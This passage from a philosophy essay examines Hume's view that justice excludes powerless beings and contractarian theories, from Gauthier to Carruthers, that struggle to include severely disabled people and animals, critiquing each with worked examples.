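This makes the injustice of taking the land depend on relative strength. If the Europeans had been as powerful as they imagined, Hume's argument would imply that taking the land broke no rule of justice, however inhumane it was. The people who lost their homes could reasonably find this a strange account of what was wrong, since they would have lost the same fields either way, and greater power on the Europeans' side does not seem to make the taking any less a theft.

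Hume's last example is women. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to something like slavery and made them incapable of owning property. Men acting together have enough physical force in every country to maintain this "severe tyranny". But he thinks women are commonly able to break the male alliance through charm and persuasion, and so share in the rights of society.

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks that Hume had women in mind throughout the passage and added equality to his conditions because of them. The *Treatise* had defended rules of chastity that placed extra duties on women, which naturally raised the question of whether women had any part in making those rules or men had arranged them among themselves. Louzada (2022), in *Moral Progress and the condition of women in David Hume's social philosophy*, argues that Hume does not exclude women from justice in advance,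 since justice begins in the family. That may be right about where justice begins, but by Hume's own account, belonging to a family has not secured property for women in many nations.

Reid found it absurd that women should owe their rights to their skill and charms. Hume's word "commonly" raises a further difficulty, because some women have no influence over any man, and Hume doesn't say what they are owed. Perhaps he would say that the rules most women have won protect the others too. If so, a being can have rights without any power of its own, as long as others like it have some.

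Limongi points out that Hume first says what would follow if such creatures existed, then turns to real groups. She thinks he is asking whether those groups fit the description, and his wording supports her on two of the three, Native Americans and women. He calls men's power over women "tyranny", which is an odd word for a use of power that wrongs nobody. He leaves less room for doubt about whether animals fit.

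### Equal strength or the power to hit back

Baier says that the equality Hume requires for justice is the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. This is less demanding than the rough equality of power that scholars often take him to require. A landowner with fifty armed men is far stronger than his tenant, but the tenant can still set fire to the landowner's barn. If that is enough, almost any adult human qualifies, and Hume's condition excludes far fewer people than it first appears to.

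According to Zagorac, Hope suggests that by speaking of a "species" Hume rules out such a great imbalance between human beings. Jacqueline Taylor, whom Zagorac also cites, agrees that humans can make their resentment felt, but adds "except in extreme cases". That exception matters a good deal, because a man in a coma, a newborn baby or a prisoner chained to a wall can't retaliate.

The condition could also count against humanity as a whole. Barry imagined our species meeting another with much more advanced technology, so that we would be the powerless creatures. According to Zagorac, he concluded that justice would be suspended even among humans. It isn't obvious why that would follow, since humans could still rob and resent one another, and rules between them would still be useful unless the newcomers kept taking everything. But under this condition the newcomers would owe us no justice,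 and a reader who accepted Hume's argument about the weaker species would have no grounds to complain.

Baier also objects to the idea that only those who help to make the rules can have rights under them. Children don't make laws, yet adults can make laws that give children rights. She therefore proposes a charitable reading of Hume, on which the rules of the strong might not protect the weak, and the weak can't depend on them. This is hard to dispute as an observation about the world, but Hume made the stronger claim that we would not be under any restraint of justice toward the creatures, not just that they couldn't count on our respecting it.

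Limongi tries to close the gap with Hume's theory of sympathy. Hume thought that seeing signs of anger or grief in someone produces a similar feeling in the observer. If so, Limongi argues, any feeling creature that lives among us can make us feel its resentment to some degree. But this seems to confuse feeling a creature's resentment with feeling the effects of that resentment. A master who winces at his servant's anger feels the resentment. Being poisoned by the servant would be an effect of it, and Hume's creatures could never produce effects of that kind.

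Adam Smith, Hume's friend, offers a better answer. Pack and Schliesser explain that Smith thought Hume gave too little attention to resentment and too much to reflection on what is useful. Smith observed that hardly anyone considers that society would collapse without justice, but even quite unthinking people hate fraud and betrayal and like to see them punished. If onlookers can resent a wrong done to someone else, the victim doesn't have to be able to retaliate. A human who sees his neighbour steal the basket may take the weaver's side, and he has the power to retaliate that the weaver lacks.

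This would extend justice to the creatures, at least where they have friends. But their protection would then depend on who happens to be watching, and a theft is unjust even if nobody sees it. Smith's onlookers must also think the weaver has suffered an injustice, or they would pity it without resenting the theft. So their resentment may be evidence that the creature already has a claim rather than an explanation of how it got one.

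### How trade between societies widens justice

After the three examples, Hume describes how justice spreads, starting with people who are each entirely self-sufficient and never meet. He says they would have no use for justice. Reid replied that they would have no use for friendship or generosity either, so if the case showed that justice is artificial, it would show the same of every social virtue.

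Then Hume adds relationships one at a time. A couple have children, and the family needs rules to hold together, but these apply only within the family. When several families join into one society, the rules cover everyone in it but no one outside. If several societies then deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage", the boundaries of justice grow again, in proportion to the breadth of people's outlook and the strength of their connections. Hume says history, experience and reason all teach us about this progress.

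This is probably the closest Hume comes to the view that we owe consideration to those we can trade with. Suppose one valley has salt, another has wool, and the two have had nothing to do with each other. Once they start trading, a trader from the salt valley needs to know that nobody will seize his donkey on the road, and the wool valley needs him to come back next year. Both sides then have a reason to respect the property of people they had ignored.

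But a traveller may arrive from a country before any trade with it begins. Suppose a storm washes a sailor ashore from a country nobody has heard of, with a chest of good tools. His hosts feed him and keep the tools. If the rules of property don't protect outsiders, the hosts have been humane and have done him no injustice. Most people would say that the hosts stole his tools, without first asking whether his country was likely to send more ships.

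The previous section distinguished how a moral practice arose from what justifies it. Hume's stages plausibly explain how people came to care about strangers' property, but they may not settle which strangers have property worth respecting. Hume can't easily separate the two questions, because he holds that usefulness is both the origin of justice and the whole of its merit. A reader who thinks the sailor was robbed can accept Hume's history and reject his claim about merit.

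Limongi takes the whole passage to be about this widening. She reads Hume as asking how a society that already has rules treats weaker groups, and what might bring those groups under the rules. Her reading fits the order of the text, since the paragraphs on widening come immediately after the one on American Indians and women. But it doesn't help the basket maker much, because on Hume's account dealings between societies extend justice when both sides need rules, and a side that can take whatever it wants needs them much less. Historians would have to settle whether trade restrained stronger peoples in practice.

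### What gentle usage protects

Hume thinks that humanity still binds us to treat the creatures gently, even though justice doesn't apply to them. As Zagorac puts it, they can be victims of inhumanity but not of injustice. Even in a famine, when the rules of property lapse, Hume allows people to provide for themselves only by means that humanity permits.

Hume is harsher about enemies. He thinks a good man among ruffians need not concern himself with people who no longer deserve his care, and a nation fighting opponents who observe no rules of war must make each encounter as bloody as possible for the aggressors. These people could keep the rules but refuse to. The creatures have refused nothing, so Hume has no similar reason to withdraw kindness from them. Lister's distinction between being unwilling and being unable to reciprocate helps explain the difference, although Hume doesn't draw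 it himself.

Humanity in Hume's sense is a preference for the happiness of others over their misery, which doesn't depend on getting anything back. Zagorac stresses that the people we feel it for need not take an interest in us or even know that we exist. We should therefore be gentle with the creatures because of how things go for them. That gives them moral standing as this reference defines it, even though they have no rights. Someone who quotes the passage to show that we owe nothing to those who can't bargain or fight leaves out Hume's requirement that we treat them gently.

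Defenders of Hume often reply only that he excluded the creatures from justice, not from morality. Zagorac accepts this but doubts that humanity gives the creatures enough protection. One reason is that people feel it more widely than they act on it. Most people are sorry to hear of distant suffering but do nothing about it, and Hume himself thought that nature had sensibly made us care most about those close to us. Even toward them, kindness is not always a duty. Hume recognises some duties of kindness, such as a father's duty to care for his children and a rich man's duty to share with the needy. Beyond these, Zagorac finds that he tends to treat active kindness as a mark of an admirable person rather than something everyone must do.

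She may make humanity sound more optional than it has to be. Hume says that we would be "bound" to gentle usage, and a duty of humanity can be enforceable even if the being it protects holds no right. A parliament could fine people for beating the creatures without letting the creatures sue. Hume notes that in times of shortage the authorities open private granaries without the owners' consent. Other humans would have to enforce the duty, though, and they may not care enough to pass the law.

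Zagorac's other objection is harder to answer. She argues that humanity, as Hume conceives it, operates only after our own interests are satisfied, because the creatures must give up whatever we covet. It also leaves them as weak as they were. Under a kind master, the basket maker could be warm and well fed but would have no say in anything. He might leave it enough food for the winter and still take every basket. He might also promise it a sack of salt in the spring and then change his mind. Since promises belong to justice, the creature could not complain that he had broken one.

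People acting out of kindness can also override what the creatures want. Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, argues that Hume's best answer to the usual objections commits him to an odious form of paternalism. Zagorac retells Ridge's example of people on an advanced spaceship who find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers can move them to another planet where they would live just as well. The inhabitants understand the danger and refuse to go, so the travellers move them by force, believing they are doing good.

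Some people will think the travellers were right, since the alternative was to let everyone die. But the example doesn't need so large a disaster. If humanity is the only restraint, the same reasoning would let a master move the basket maker to a drier hut that it dislikes. He would act from real concern for its welfare, and he might even be right that the drier hut is better for it. Hume says that the creatures can't make us feel the effects of their resentment, which suggests that they have some. This counts against the defence that creatures so used to obeying wouldn't mind.

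Reid thought that need could give the weak a claim of justice as well as a claim on our kindness. In a family, he says, justice requires that children who are too young or too sick to work get what they need from the common stock. He regards all of humanity as God's family, so he holds that people who can't provide for themselves have a claim on what others would otherwise store for the future. A reader who doesn't share his religion can still accept his principle that an innocent person's right to the necessities of life comes before a rich person's right to his riches. On that principle, a sick child's claim to food doesn't depend on whether she could ever pay for it or fight for it.

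## People with severe intellectual disabilities

Some human beings can neither reason nor resist well enough to bargain, whereas Hume's creatures can at least reason. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* uses the definition in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, according to which people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities need constant support and can't make responsible decisions about their own welfare or anyone else's. Some speak a little, though not to explain things, and those with the most profound disabilities express their wishes mostly without words. A woman in this position may love music and be frightened of dogs, but she can't negotiate, and others have no reason to fear her.

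People who shut others out of agreements have often been wrong about the facts. For example, evidence could correct Europeans who thought Native Americans were too primitive to make contracts. Beaudry points out that evidence may not help people with severe intellectual disabilities in the same way, because they may lack the abilities needed to make a contract. If they do, their case tests whether someone who cannot make contracts can still have moral standing.

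### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most influential modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest. According to Cook's *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* (2015), Gauthier thinks people would have no use for morality if all their dealings were like sales in a perfect market, since self-interest alone would make everyone as well off as they could be. Outside such a market, pursuing self-interest can leave everyone worse off than cooperating would. Suppose Anna's corn ripens this week and Ben's next week, and each needs the other's help to harvest it all. Once Ben has helped Anna, she gains nothing by helping him. Ben expects this, so he doesn't help her, and both lose part of their crop.

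Gauthier answers that Anna should become the kind of person who keeps agreements with others who keep them. If Ben can tell that she is like this, he will help her, and she will end up with more corn than a cheat would. Many critics doubt that becoming such a person is in her interest. But even if it is, she gives up the chance to cheat only so that people who do the same will cooperate with her. This gives her no reason to show restraint toward someone who can't return it.

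Gauthier also says that nobody may bargain from a position he has improved by making someone else worse off. If Ben has taken Anna's plough, he can't bargain as its owner. Gauthier calls this limit the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. He defends it on the practical ground that people who accept bad terms out of desperation won't keep them willingly.

The parties then have to divide what they gain by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that Gauthier proposed in 2013, which measures each party's gain as a proportion of the most that party could have gained and makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. Suppose Anna would save 40 sacks of corn on her own and Ben would save 60, but together they save 120. Cooperation adds 20 sacks, and the most either could gain is all 20, so the rule gives each of them 10 extra sacks. Gauthier's original rule, which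 measured what each side concedes, gives the same result here.

Now suppose Clara, who has a severe intellectual disability, lives nearby and can't help with the harvest. Anna and Clara together would save 40 sacks, the same number Anna would save alone, so they have no gain to divide. The proviso doesn't help Clara either, because its purpose is to make bargains last and Anna doesn't expect to bargain with her.

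Gauthier accepted this result. In a passage quoted in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2019), he admits that rules based on mutual advantage don't always match the "plain duties" of ordinary morality. He says that animals, the unborn and "the congenitally handicapped and defective" all "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Gauthier offers little support for reading the last phrase to mean that some other kind of morality covers the people he leaves out. On the next page, in a passage that Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, he asks what weight an objection from moral intuition can have "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice". Someone who feels no affection for Clara would then have no reason to restrain himself toward her unless other people made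 him.

Cook defends Gauthier by arguing that people avoid thinking about poverty and about how severely disabled people live, so Gauthier's theory may describe their conduct more accurately than their principles do. That may be true, but people who neglect a disabled relative usually hide it or make excuses, which suggests they don't think they were free to do it. And Gauthier was asking what people have reason to do, which we can't determine from their bad behaviour.

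Gauthier had a better reason for distrusting one-sided relationships. He worried that affection can lead people to accept arrangements that leave them much worse off, and he thought his theory could help women in particular to object. Clara's mother may well have such a complaint if she gave up her job because nobody else would look after Clara. Her complaint would be against the neighbours who left her to do all the work, since Clara isn't exploiting anyone. Gauthier's theory makes this complaint hard to state, because it gives the neighbours no duty to Clara that they could be failing to share. Beaudry cites the philosopher Susan Dimock's remark that relationships between carers and the completely infirm are perhaps beyond morality, since the two can't benefit each other.

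### Unable to agree, or with too little to offer

Philosophers call the general difficulty the exclusion problem. Cook distinguishes two forms. Some people can't understand or make agreements, while others have so little to offer that nobody would benefit from an agreement with them. The two groups only partly overlap. A man who can't follow a tenancy contract may do useful work in a plant nursery. A woman who is almost completely paralysed may negotiate well and still need care that costs more than she can earn.

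Gauthier's theory doesn't exclude people just because they can't expressly consent, since, as Eggers points out, the agreement in modern contractarian theories is purely hypothetical. Whether the theory's rules cover Clara depends on whether self-interested people would get enough from her to have reason to accept such rules.

Eriksson (2022) explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that contributing something isn't enough, because including a person must leave the others better off. Someone who produces 8,000 a year but needs support costing 30,000 leaves them 22,000 worse off. Being useful may not be enough either. According to Peter Vallentyne, whom Van Schoelandt quotes, Gauthier leaves out those who offer nothing beyond what others "can obtain unilaterally". So if Clara could carry water but couldn't refuse to carry it, her work would earn her no protection, and Hume's basket maker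 was in the same position.

Some philosophers try to count restraint as a contribution. Eriksson gives the example of two musicians who both need quiet to practise, so each contributes by staying silent while the other plays. On this view, Clara contributes by keeping the law. But people give something in return for restraint only when they have something to fear, and Clara could do little damage. Besides, if she offers only restraint, she can expect only restraint in return, so her neighbours wouldn't assault her but wouldn't feed her either.

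Contractualists hold that rules must be justifiable to each person, so the harder question for them is how to include people who can't make agreements. Nicholas Southwood, a contractualist, suggests that trustees could speak for them. Cook objects that this gives them a lower standing than people who speak for themselves. He proposes lowering the requirement for inclusion from making agreements to sharing goals. An adult and a small child who put toys away together share a goal and come to rely on each other, though neither has promised anything. Many people with intellectual disabilities can do this too, and Cook would include them as equals.

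His proposal includes many more people, but he accepts that it excludes those who can't share goals, such as people in a persistent vegetative state. Some people with the most profound disabilities may also be unable to share goals, and whether someone can help tidy up seems a poor guide to whether others may let her go hungry. Trustees can speak for people who share no goals with anyone. Cook's worry that needing a trustee lowers a person's standing seems too strong, since a baby also needs someone to speak for it and few people think it matters less for that reason.

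### Rehabilitation and insurance

In 2005, Lawrence Becker tried to show that self-interested people have good reasons to include nearly everyone with a disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he began with people who already contribute, or who could with rehabilitation or changes to their surroundings. Cooperation produces gains, so others lose when someone who could work has no chance to. Society can therefore pay for this help and expect a contribution in return.

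This covers a lot of people, but it makes their claim depend on the financial return. Suppose training costs 30,000 and enables a man to produce 4,000 a year more than his support costs. The others get their money back in seven and a half years. They will want to train him if he is 25, but not if he is 60 and will retire at 65, although he may want the work just as much. Eriksson argues more generally that self-interested contributors would fund rehabilitation only where they gained more than they spent. No amount of training for Clara would bring them a profit.

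For people who can't become contributors, Becker proposed a mutual insurance scheme that pays for a dignified standard of care. Suppose 1 person in 100 needs care costing 50,000 a year. A premium of 500 from each of the 100 would cover it, or about 505 from each of the other 99 if the person who needs care has no income. Someone who doesn't know whether she will need care benefits from this insurance, because most people would rather pay 500 for certain than run a 1 in 100 risk of a 50,000 bill.

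But people usually know whether they are affected, and the encyclopedia entry objects that healthy people would have no reason to pay as much as people who are already disabled. In the example, the 99 who know they are not affected gain nothing from paying. If they all leave the scheme, the remaining member's premium is 50,000, the price of her care.

Becker's scheme still works for risks people have yet to face. Suppose half the cases result from accidents and illnesses in adult life. A healthy adult then has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of needing the care, and a fair premium would be about 250. Self-interested adults might well buy that policy. However, the manual classes intellectual disability as a disorder of development, and these adults would have no reason to extend the policy to people with disabilities from birth, because a healthy adult runs no risk of having been born with one.

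Future parents run the risk that their child might be severely disabled. They could buy insurance before the child is conceived, and many probably would. But they would buy it because they expect to love the child or to pay for its care, and people who don't plan to have children wouldn't buy it. The child's care would then depend on what its parents had bought.

If nobody knew their own condition, everyone would have a reason to pay the equal premium. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides such facts, so people choose principles without knowing their own talents or place in society. Gauthier's bargainers know all about themselves, and a contractarian who hides these facts from them needs a reason other than their self-interest. Even Rawls's veil may not be enough. Beaudry points out that the people behind it represent only those who can cooperate fully throughout their lives.

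Contractualists can say that nobody could reasonably reject an equal premium. According to the encyclopedia entry, they must then explain why the same argument doesn't apply to every kind of bad luck. Samuel Freeman, a defender of Rawls, would add an insurance scheme after a society has settled its basic principles. Lister thinks such additions look ad hoc, because they are motivated more by the conviction that disabled people have legitimate claims than by the theory. That conviction may be sound, but if it is the real reason for the scheme, the scheme doesn't rest on mutual advantage.

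### Trust as a contribution

Francis and Silvers (2005), in *Justice through trust*, want to replace the view of society as a bargain with one based on trust. People who trust one another spend less on locks, lawyers and supervision. Francis and Silvers argue that disabled people can help to build this trust, and that their dependence on others may even make them better at building it.

Francis and Silvers have two mechanisms in mind. In the first, a woman who relies on carers can put aside her fear of neglect and stay hopeful, which makes her carers' lives better too. The second works through onlookers. In a passage that Beaudry quotes, Francis and Silvers ask how anyone could better judge whether others are fair than by seeing how they treat "people unable to proffer material incentives or impose penalties".

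This has some merit. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to lend Ben her plough. He has always dealt honestly with his customers, but they could have gone elsewhere if he hadn't. If he also visits Clara every Sunday, though she can't reward him or punish him for missing a week, Anna learns something about him that his customers couldn't have told her, and Clara has made it easier for Anna and Ben to cooperate.

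But Anna learns less about Ben from his visits if she doesn't already think that neglecting Clara would be bad. If everyone in the village accepted that Clara falls outside morality, Ben could ignore her without seeming dishonest, just as a shopkeeper can let a houseplant die without losing anyone's trust. Francis and Silvers could answer that his kindness reveals a reliable temperament whatever the villagers think he owes her. Perhaps it does, but he could show the same temperament by looking after an old horse, so the villagers wouldn't need him to visit Clara to judge whether to trust him.

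Beaudry raises a different problem, which is that "trust" covers two attitudes. A commuter who leaves her purse on a busy metro platform can trust that someone will take it, in the sense of confidently predicting it. Trade may need little more than reliable predictions. Clara trusts her carer in a richer sense, because she relies on him to want what is good for her. The argument requires that more trust like Clara's in care homes lead to more of the predictive kind in business, but it needn't.

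Eriksson doubts that the benefit would cover the cost. People without disabilities can be trusting too, and disabled people vary in temperament as much as everyone else. If Clara's claim to care rested on the trust she created, being suspicious and screaming at her carers would weaken it, even though she might then need more care. Eriksson raises a similar objection to the suggestion that dependent people could contribute love. A person whose life depends on making her provider feel loved is in a dangerous relationship, because the provider can abuse her without losing anything he is entitled to.

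Beaudry also considers less personal contributions. Clara's needs create jobs for carers, and they may encourage medical advances that later help other people. Public money could create as many jobs in a yoga mat factory, though. Most people would think care was the better use of the money, but they think so because they already believe that what happens to Clara matters.

### A game in which people share with those who cannot contribute

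Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that critics have wrongly assumed that a system of mutual advantage must limit its benefits to contributors. He doesn't try to show that the vulnerable make a hidden contribution, but describes a game in which self-interested players share with everyone. Eriksson explains the version of this game in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*.

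The players meet in pairs, with a new partner in each round, and the game has no fixed end. Chance decides who is active in each round. An active player may be a provider, who produces a good and offers part of it to the other player. If the recipient is also active, she can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can't do anything, so the provider could keep the whole good. Ordinary players are inactive some of the time, as people are when they fall ill.

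Vanderschraaf then supposes that everyone follows these rules:

- A provider offers half of the good to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one.
- A player becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and refuses every offer from a guilty one, even a generous offer.

A player who is always inactive never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty, and every innocent provider who meets her gives her half. Suppose the good is worth 10 and Ben meets Clara, who is always inactive. He gains 5 by keeping all of it instead of half. If he then loses 2 in each later round because of his guilty record, he is worse off after three more rounds. Ben therefore has a selfish reason to share with Clara, as long as the game is likely to continue and the other players know what he did.

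The players also need a reason to prefer these rules to others. Each player gives up half of the good when paired with an inactive partner, but gets half when inactive. Vanderschraaf shows that if all the players are inactive often enough, this is better for everyone than sharing only with active players. He adds that even a provider whose recipients are all inactive does better if everyone shares with everyone, provided that the provider is also inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

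Eriksson's main objection is that the contributors would do better with a third option, sharing with people who are temporarily inactive and excluding those who always will be. This is easy to see in Sugden's simpler version of the game, which is based on the collections British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state. A worker who failed to pay when payment was due lost his claim to help until he paid again. The group can include people who can never pay simply by treating them as members in good standing.

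Suppose the group has 20 members, 18 of them able workers and two who can never pay. A different member is sick each week for 20 weeks, and each able worker who is healthy gives that member 1 pound. Over the 20 weeks, each able worker pays 19 pounds and receives 17. If a pound is worth three times as much to him when he is sick, the scheme leaves him the equivalent of 32 pounds better off than no scheme would. If the able workers exclude the two who can't pay, he pays only 17 pounds, still receives 17, and is 34 pounds better off.

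No worker could gain by breaking the inclusive rule on his own, because he would lose his claim to help. But all 18 could gain by agreeing to change it. Eriksson adds that almost any behaviour can survive among self-interested people if they punish those who depart from it. Suitable penalties could also get everyone to wear a hat on Tuesdays. The game shows that sharing with Clara could last once it was the custom, but not why selfish people would adopt it.

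They would have a reason to help Clara if they couldn't tell who was permanently unable to contribute, because they would then have to help either all inactive people or none, and would probably choose to help them all. But severe disabilities are usually easy to recognise. Even if they weren't, it would be strange for Clara's claim to assistance to depend on her doctors' failure to diagnose her.

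Sugden doesn't think the relationship between the able workers and the others is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might tacitly agree to help each other, but neither would make such an agreement with someone who could never help. He still thinks real workers would probably include people who can't pay, because those used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should pay can easily come to think that everyone should pay if they can. It would also be inhumane to deny help to colleagues who can't pay through no fault of their own. Like Hume, Sugden calls this an obligation of humanity, and he doesn't see why it would matter whether it was one of justice.

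This is a plausible account of how such a scheme might come to include everyone. But if the 18 workers later thought of saving themselves 2 pounds, their interests would favour the change, and only the obligation of humanity would give them a reason not to make it.

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics often conflate. The first is that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect vulnerable people, and Vanderschraaf answers this with his game. The second is that such a system probably won't protect them, which Van Schoelandt leaves to further research. The third is that it doesn't guarantee their protection. He concedes this and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice.

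Critics want to know whether the 18 workers would wrong the other two by excluding them. This is less than asking a theory to guarantee that people behave well, which would be too much. Mutual advantage among contributors can't explain why excluding the two would be wrong, since both schemes provide it.

Vanderschraaf concludes that his theory may include too many beings rather than too few. If beings don't have to contribute, a society based on mutual advantage might also require its members to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. That is a fair warning, but it comes from the same gap in the theory. The game works for whoever the players decide to treat as innocent, and it includes no rule for deciding who that should be.

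### Who decides what counts as a contribution

All these replies assume that we know who can contribute. Allen Buchanan objects that who can contribute depends on how people have designed their society. A man who can't read may do a full day's work on a farm where the foreman gives instructions aloud. If the farm changes to written orders, he can contribute much less, although he is just as strong and willing. Eriksson similarly argues that people who have difficulty processing information would be less disabled in a society with more physical work.

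Buchanan criticises what he calls justice as reciprocity. According to Schmidtz (2012, *Reciprocity*), Buchanan takes it to imply that only people who can do each other favours have duties of justice to one another. We can't tell who those people are until we know how the society works. So we can't decide who should have had a say in choosing the present design by looking at who contributes under it, since another design would have produced other contributors. Buchanan says the theory can't even recognise "morally arbitrary exclusion from the class of subjects of justice" (quoted in Schmidtz 2012, *The Limits of Reciprocity*), an injustice he thinks may be as bad as any.

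A contractarian might answer that people should choose whichever design brings them the greatest net benefit, but the result depends on whose benefits they count. Suppose written orders would earn the other farm workers an extra 6,000 a year in total and cost the man who can't read his wages of 9,000. The workers should keep the spoken instructions if his loss counts and switch to written ones if it doesn't. After switching, they could truthfully say that he contributes nothing. The contractarian can reply that the man has a place in the negotiations because he contributes now. But his daughter, who has the same difficulty and grows up after the change, would never get a place because she would never have had the chance to contribute.

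The objection is strongest for people who could contribute under some realistic design. Clara probably couldn't contribute much under any of them, and Beaudry accepts that some disabled people would remain unprofitable however society was arranged. But if contribution can't decide who gets a say in the design, Clara can't be excluded for contributing nothing. A trustee would have to speak for her, and could at least insist on a design that leaves enough time and money for her care.

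### Reciprocity as one part of justice

Schmidtz agrees with Buchanan that a theory of justice should address the background against which people exchange favours. He responds by treating reciprocity as only part of justice. "No single principle is more than an element of justice," he writes, though he puts principles of reciprocity at the core of a just society. He describes a judge who owes a guilty man a favour and so gives him six months' probation, when the prosecutor wanted five years of hard labour. Returning favours is usually good, but a judge who does it when sentencing is corrupt.

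On this view, Anna and Ben owe each other fair shares of the corn because they both worked for it, and they can owe Clara care because she needs it. Someone who holds this view can still accept that reciprocity creates some duties, but not that it creates all of them. Lister's distinction between people who are unable to reciprocate and people who are unwilling also supports this view, since Clara has never refused to do her part.

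Schmidtz's answer leaves open what to do when the parts of justice conflict. Suppose a village has 50,000 to spend and can either pay for a year of Clara's care or repay the families who lent it money to dig a well. Knowing that need and reciprocity both matter doesn't help the village much. The families could probably wait a year and Clara couldn't, which is a good reason to pay for her care first. But that reason comes from comparing what each side would lose, not from a general ranking of the two principles.

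Schmidtz also says that a society's basic institutions don't have to provide everything that people are due, because people get much of it from one another. Most people do, but Clara can't seek out people who will treat her fairly, so if her family dies, she may depend on institutions for nearly everything.

Rawls was similarly modest about his theory. He set aside disabilities so severe that they prevent people from cooperating in the usual way, and he said political justice always needs other virtues to complement it. Beaudry welcomes this modesty but thinks philosophers who try to include people with severe intellectual disabilities in a social contract have mostly failed. In his view, they either don't establish a robust moral status for these people or make that status derivative or contingent.

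A status is contingent if it depends on facts that could easily have been different, such as whether the economy needs more jobs in care. It is derivative if it depends on what someone else wants. Eriksson points out that most severely disabled children have parents who love them, but that they may have nobody who loves them after their parents die. On a derivative view, Clara might lose her protection when her mother dies, even if she herself has not changed.

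Beaudry thinks one Kantian argument partly avoids this. Rational people value the things they need, such as food and company, and they can value these things for anyone else who needs them. Clara would then matter in the way other people do, and not merely because she is useful to them. He objects that the argument leaves open what people owe her in particular, and how this differs from what they owe other living things with similar needs.

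Beaudry suspects that these philosophers start by believing that people like Clara are already members of society, then look for a way to describe them as contractors. He wants to keep contracts, which he thinks suit strangers who disagree and have to live together. He also thinks contractual arguments can be useful in practice, because people may feel a stronger duty to repair an exclusion that society has caused than to help someone in need. But he thinks our relationship with people who have severe intellectual disabilities is mainly one of care or trusteeship, and that moral theory should describe it that way.

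Beaudry's proposal fits Clara's life much better than a contract does. But some beings have no carer, which was also the problem with appealing to caregiving in the case of fish. Clara's family might abandon her in an institution where nobody learns her name. Beaudry could reply that the whole community has a caring relationship with her, but then he has to explain why she belongs to the community when she has no ties to anyone in it. The simplest explanation is that she can be hungry, frightened or happy. That would also cover many animals, as the argument from marginal cases implies, and it gives the staff a reason to feed her before any of them cares about her.

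## A pet dog protected by an agreement between people

Philosophers who put animals outside justice have often accepted that a dog can be hungry, frightened or happy. They exclude animals because animals can't make agreements. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, takes this view in his *Principal Doctrines*. He thinks natural justice is a pledge that people make for their mutual benefit, neither to harm one another nor to suffer harm. He infers that animals that can't make such pledges are "without either justice or injustice". On this view, neither a wolf that kills a lamb nor a shepherd who kills the wolf does its victim an injustice.

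In the same saying, Epicurus applies this to peoples who could not or would not make such a pledge. He therefore treats those who cannot agree the same as those who refuse.

Thomas Hobbes gives a more detailed reason in *Leviathan* (1651), where he says that "to make covenants with brute beasts is impossible" because they don't understand our speech. They can't accept a right from us or transfer one to us, and a covenant needs acceptance on both sides. Hobbes also defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so by his definition nobody can do a dog an injustice.

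Both arguments are about agreements with a dog, so they leave open whether people could make an agreement with each other to protect one. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes lets a guardian act for a child and an overseer act for a bridge, provided that a government authorises them. A bridge can't accept a covenant any more than a dog can. So an agreement between people could protect a dog, if they had a reason to include it.

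### Rules that rational agents would choose

Peter Carruthers thinks rational agents agreeing on moral rules would have no reason to give a dog standing of its own. In *The Animals Issue*, an essay with the same title as his 1992 book, he accepts that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer. But he holds that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on. By a rational agent he means a creature that can govern its behaviour by general rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about the benefits and drawbacks of most of its community obeying them. Dogs can't do this, but he would give full moral standing to Martians who could.

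Carruthers uses both Rawls's version of the agreement, with its veil of ignorance, and Scanlon's, which has no veil. In both, the agents must set aside their existing moral beliefs, because the agreement is supposed to produce morality. This rules out protecting the dog by appointing someone to speak for animals, as a court might appoint a lawyer for a pet in a dispute over a will. Carruthers argues that the agents would have no motive to do this unless they already believed that animals deserved protection.

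The philosopher Tom Regan suggested hiding the agents' species from them, so that each might turn out to be a dog. Carruthers answers that Rawls's veil hides only features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and that most people don't count species among them. He admits that whoever designs the veil is then relying on moral beliefs that the agents themselves aren't allowed to use. He thinks Scanlon's version avoids this problem, because women would veto a rule that favoured men, while dogs take no part in the agreement and so can't veto a rule that favours humans.

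Babies don't take part in the agreement either, yet Carruthers gives full standing to every human being, including babies and senile people. One of his reasons, as Crescenzo (2016) reports, is a slippery-slope argument from the 1992 book. Carruthers points out that there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a normal old person and a severely senile one. If only rational agents had standing, unscrupulous people could gradually raise the threshold until it excluded some rational people. The boundary between humans and animals is sharp, so Carruthers thinks a rule based on it is much harder to abuse.

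His other reason is social stability. Suppose officials could take infants for painful medical experiments, or kill senile people for their organs, as long as they paid the relatives. Carruthers expects the relatives to resist with violence, because people care about their families as deeply as they care about anything, including morality. The agents want rules that people can live with, so they would give every human being standing. He insists that this is not a second-class status, because infants get the same basic protections as everyone else, though the argument for including them is less direct.

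### Whether only humans end up inside

The slippery slope argument depends on the boundary being vague, but a legislator could draw a sharp one by giving standing to every human being from their first birthday. This rule would include everybody who is anywhere near being a rational agent. It would also be monstrous, because younger babies would have no standing. Carruthers needs the stability argument to rule it out.

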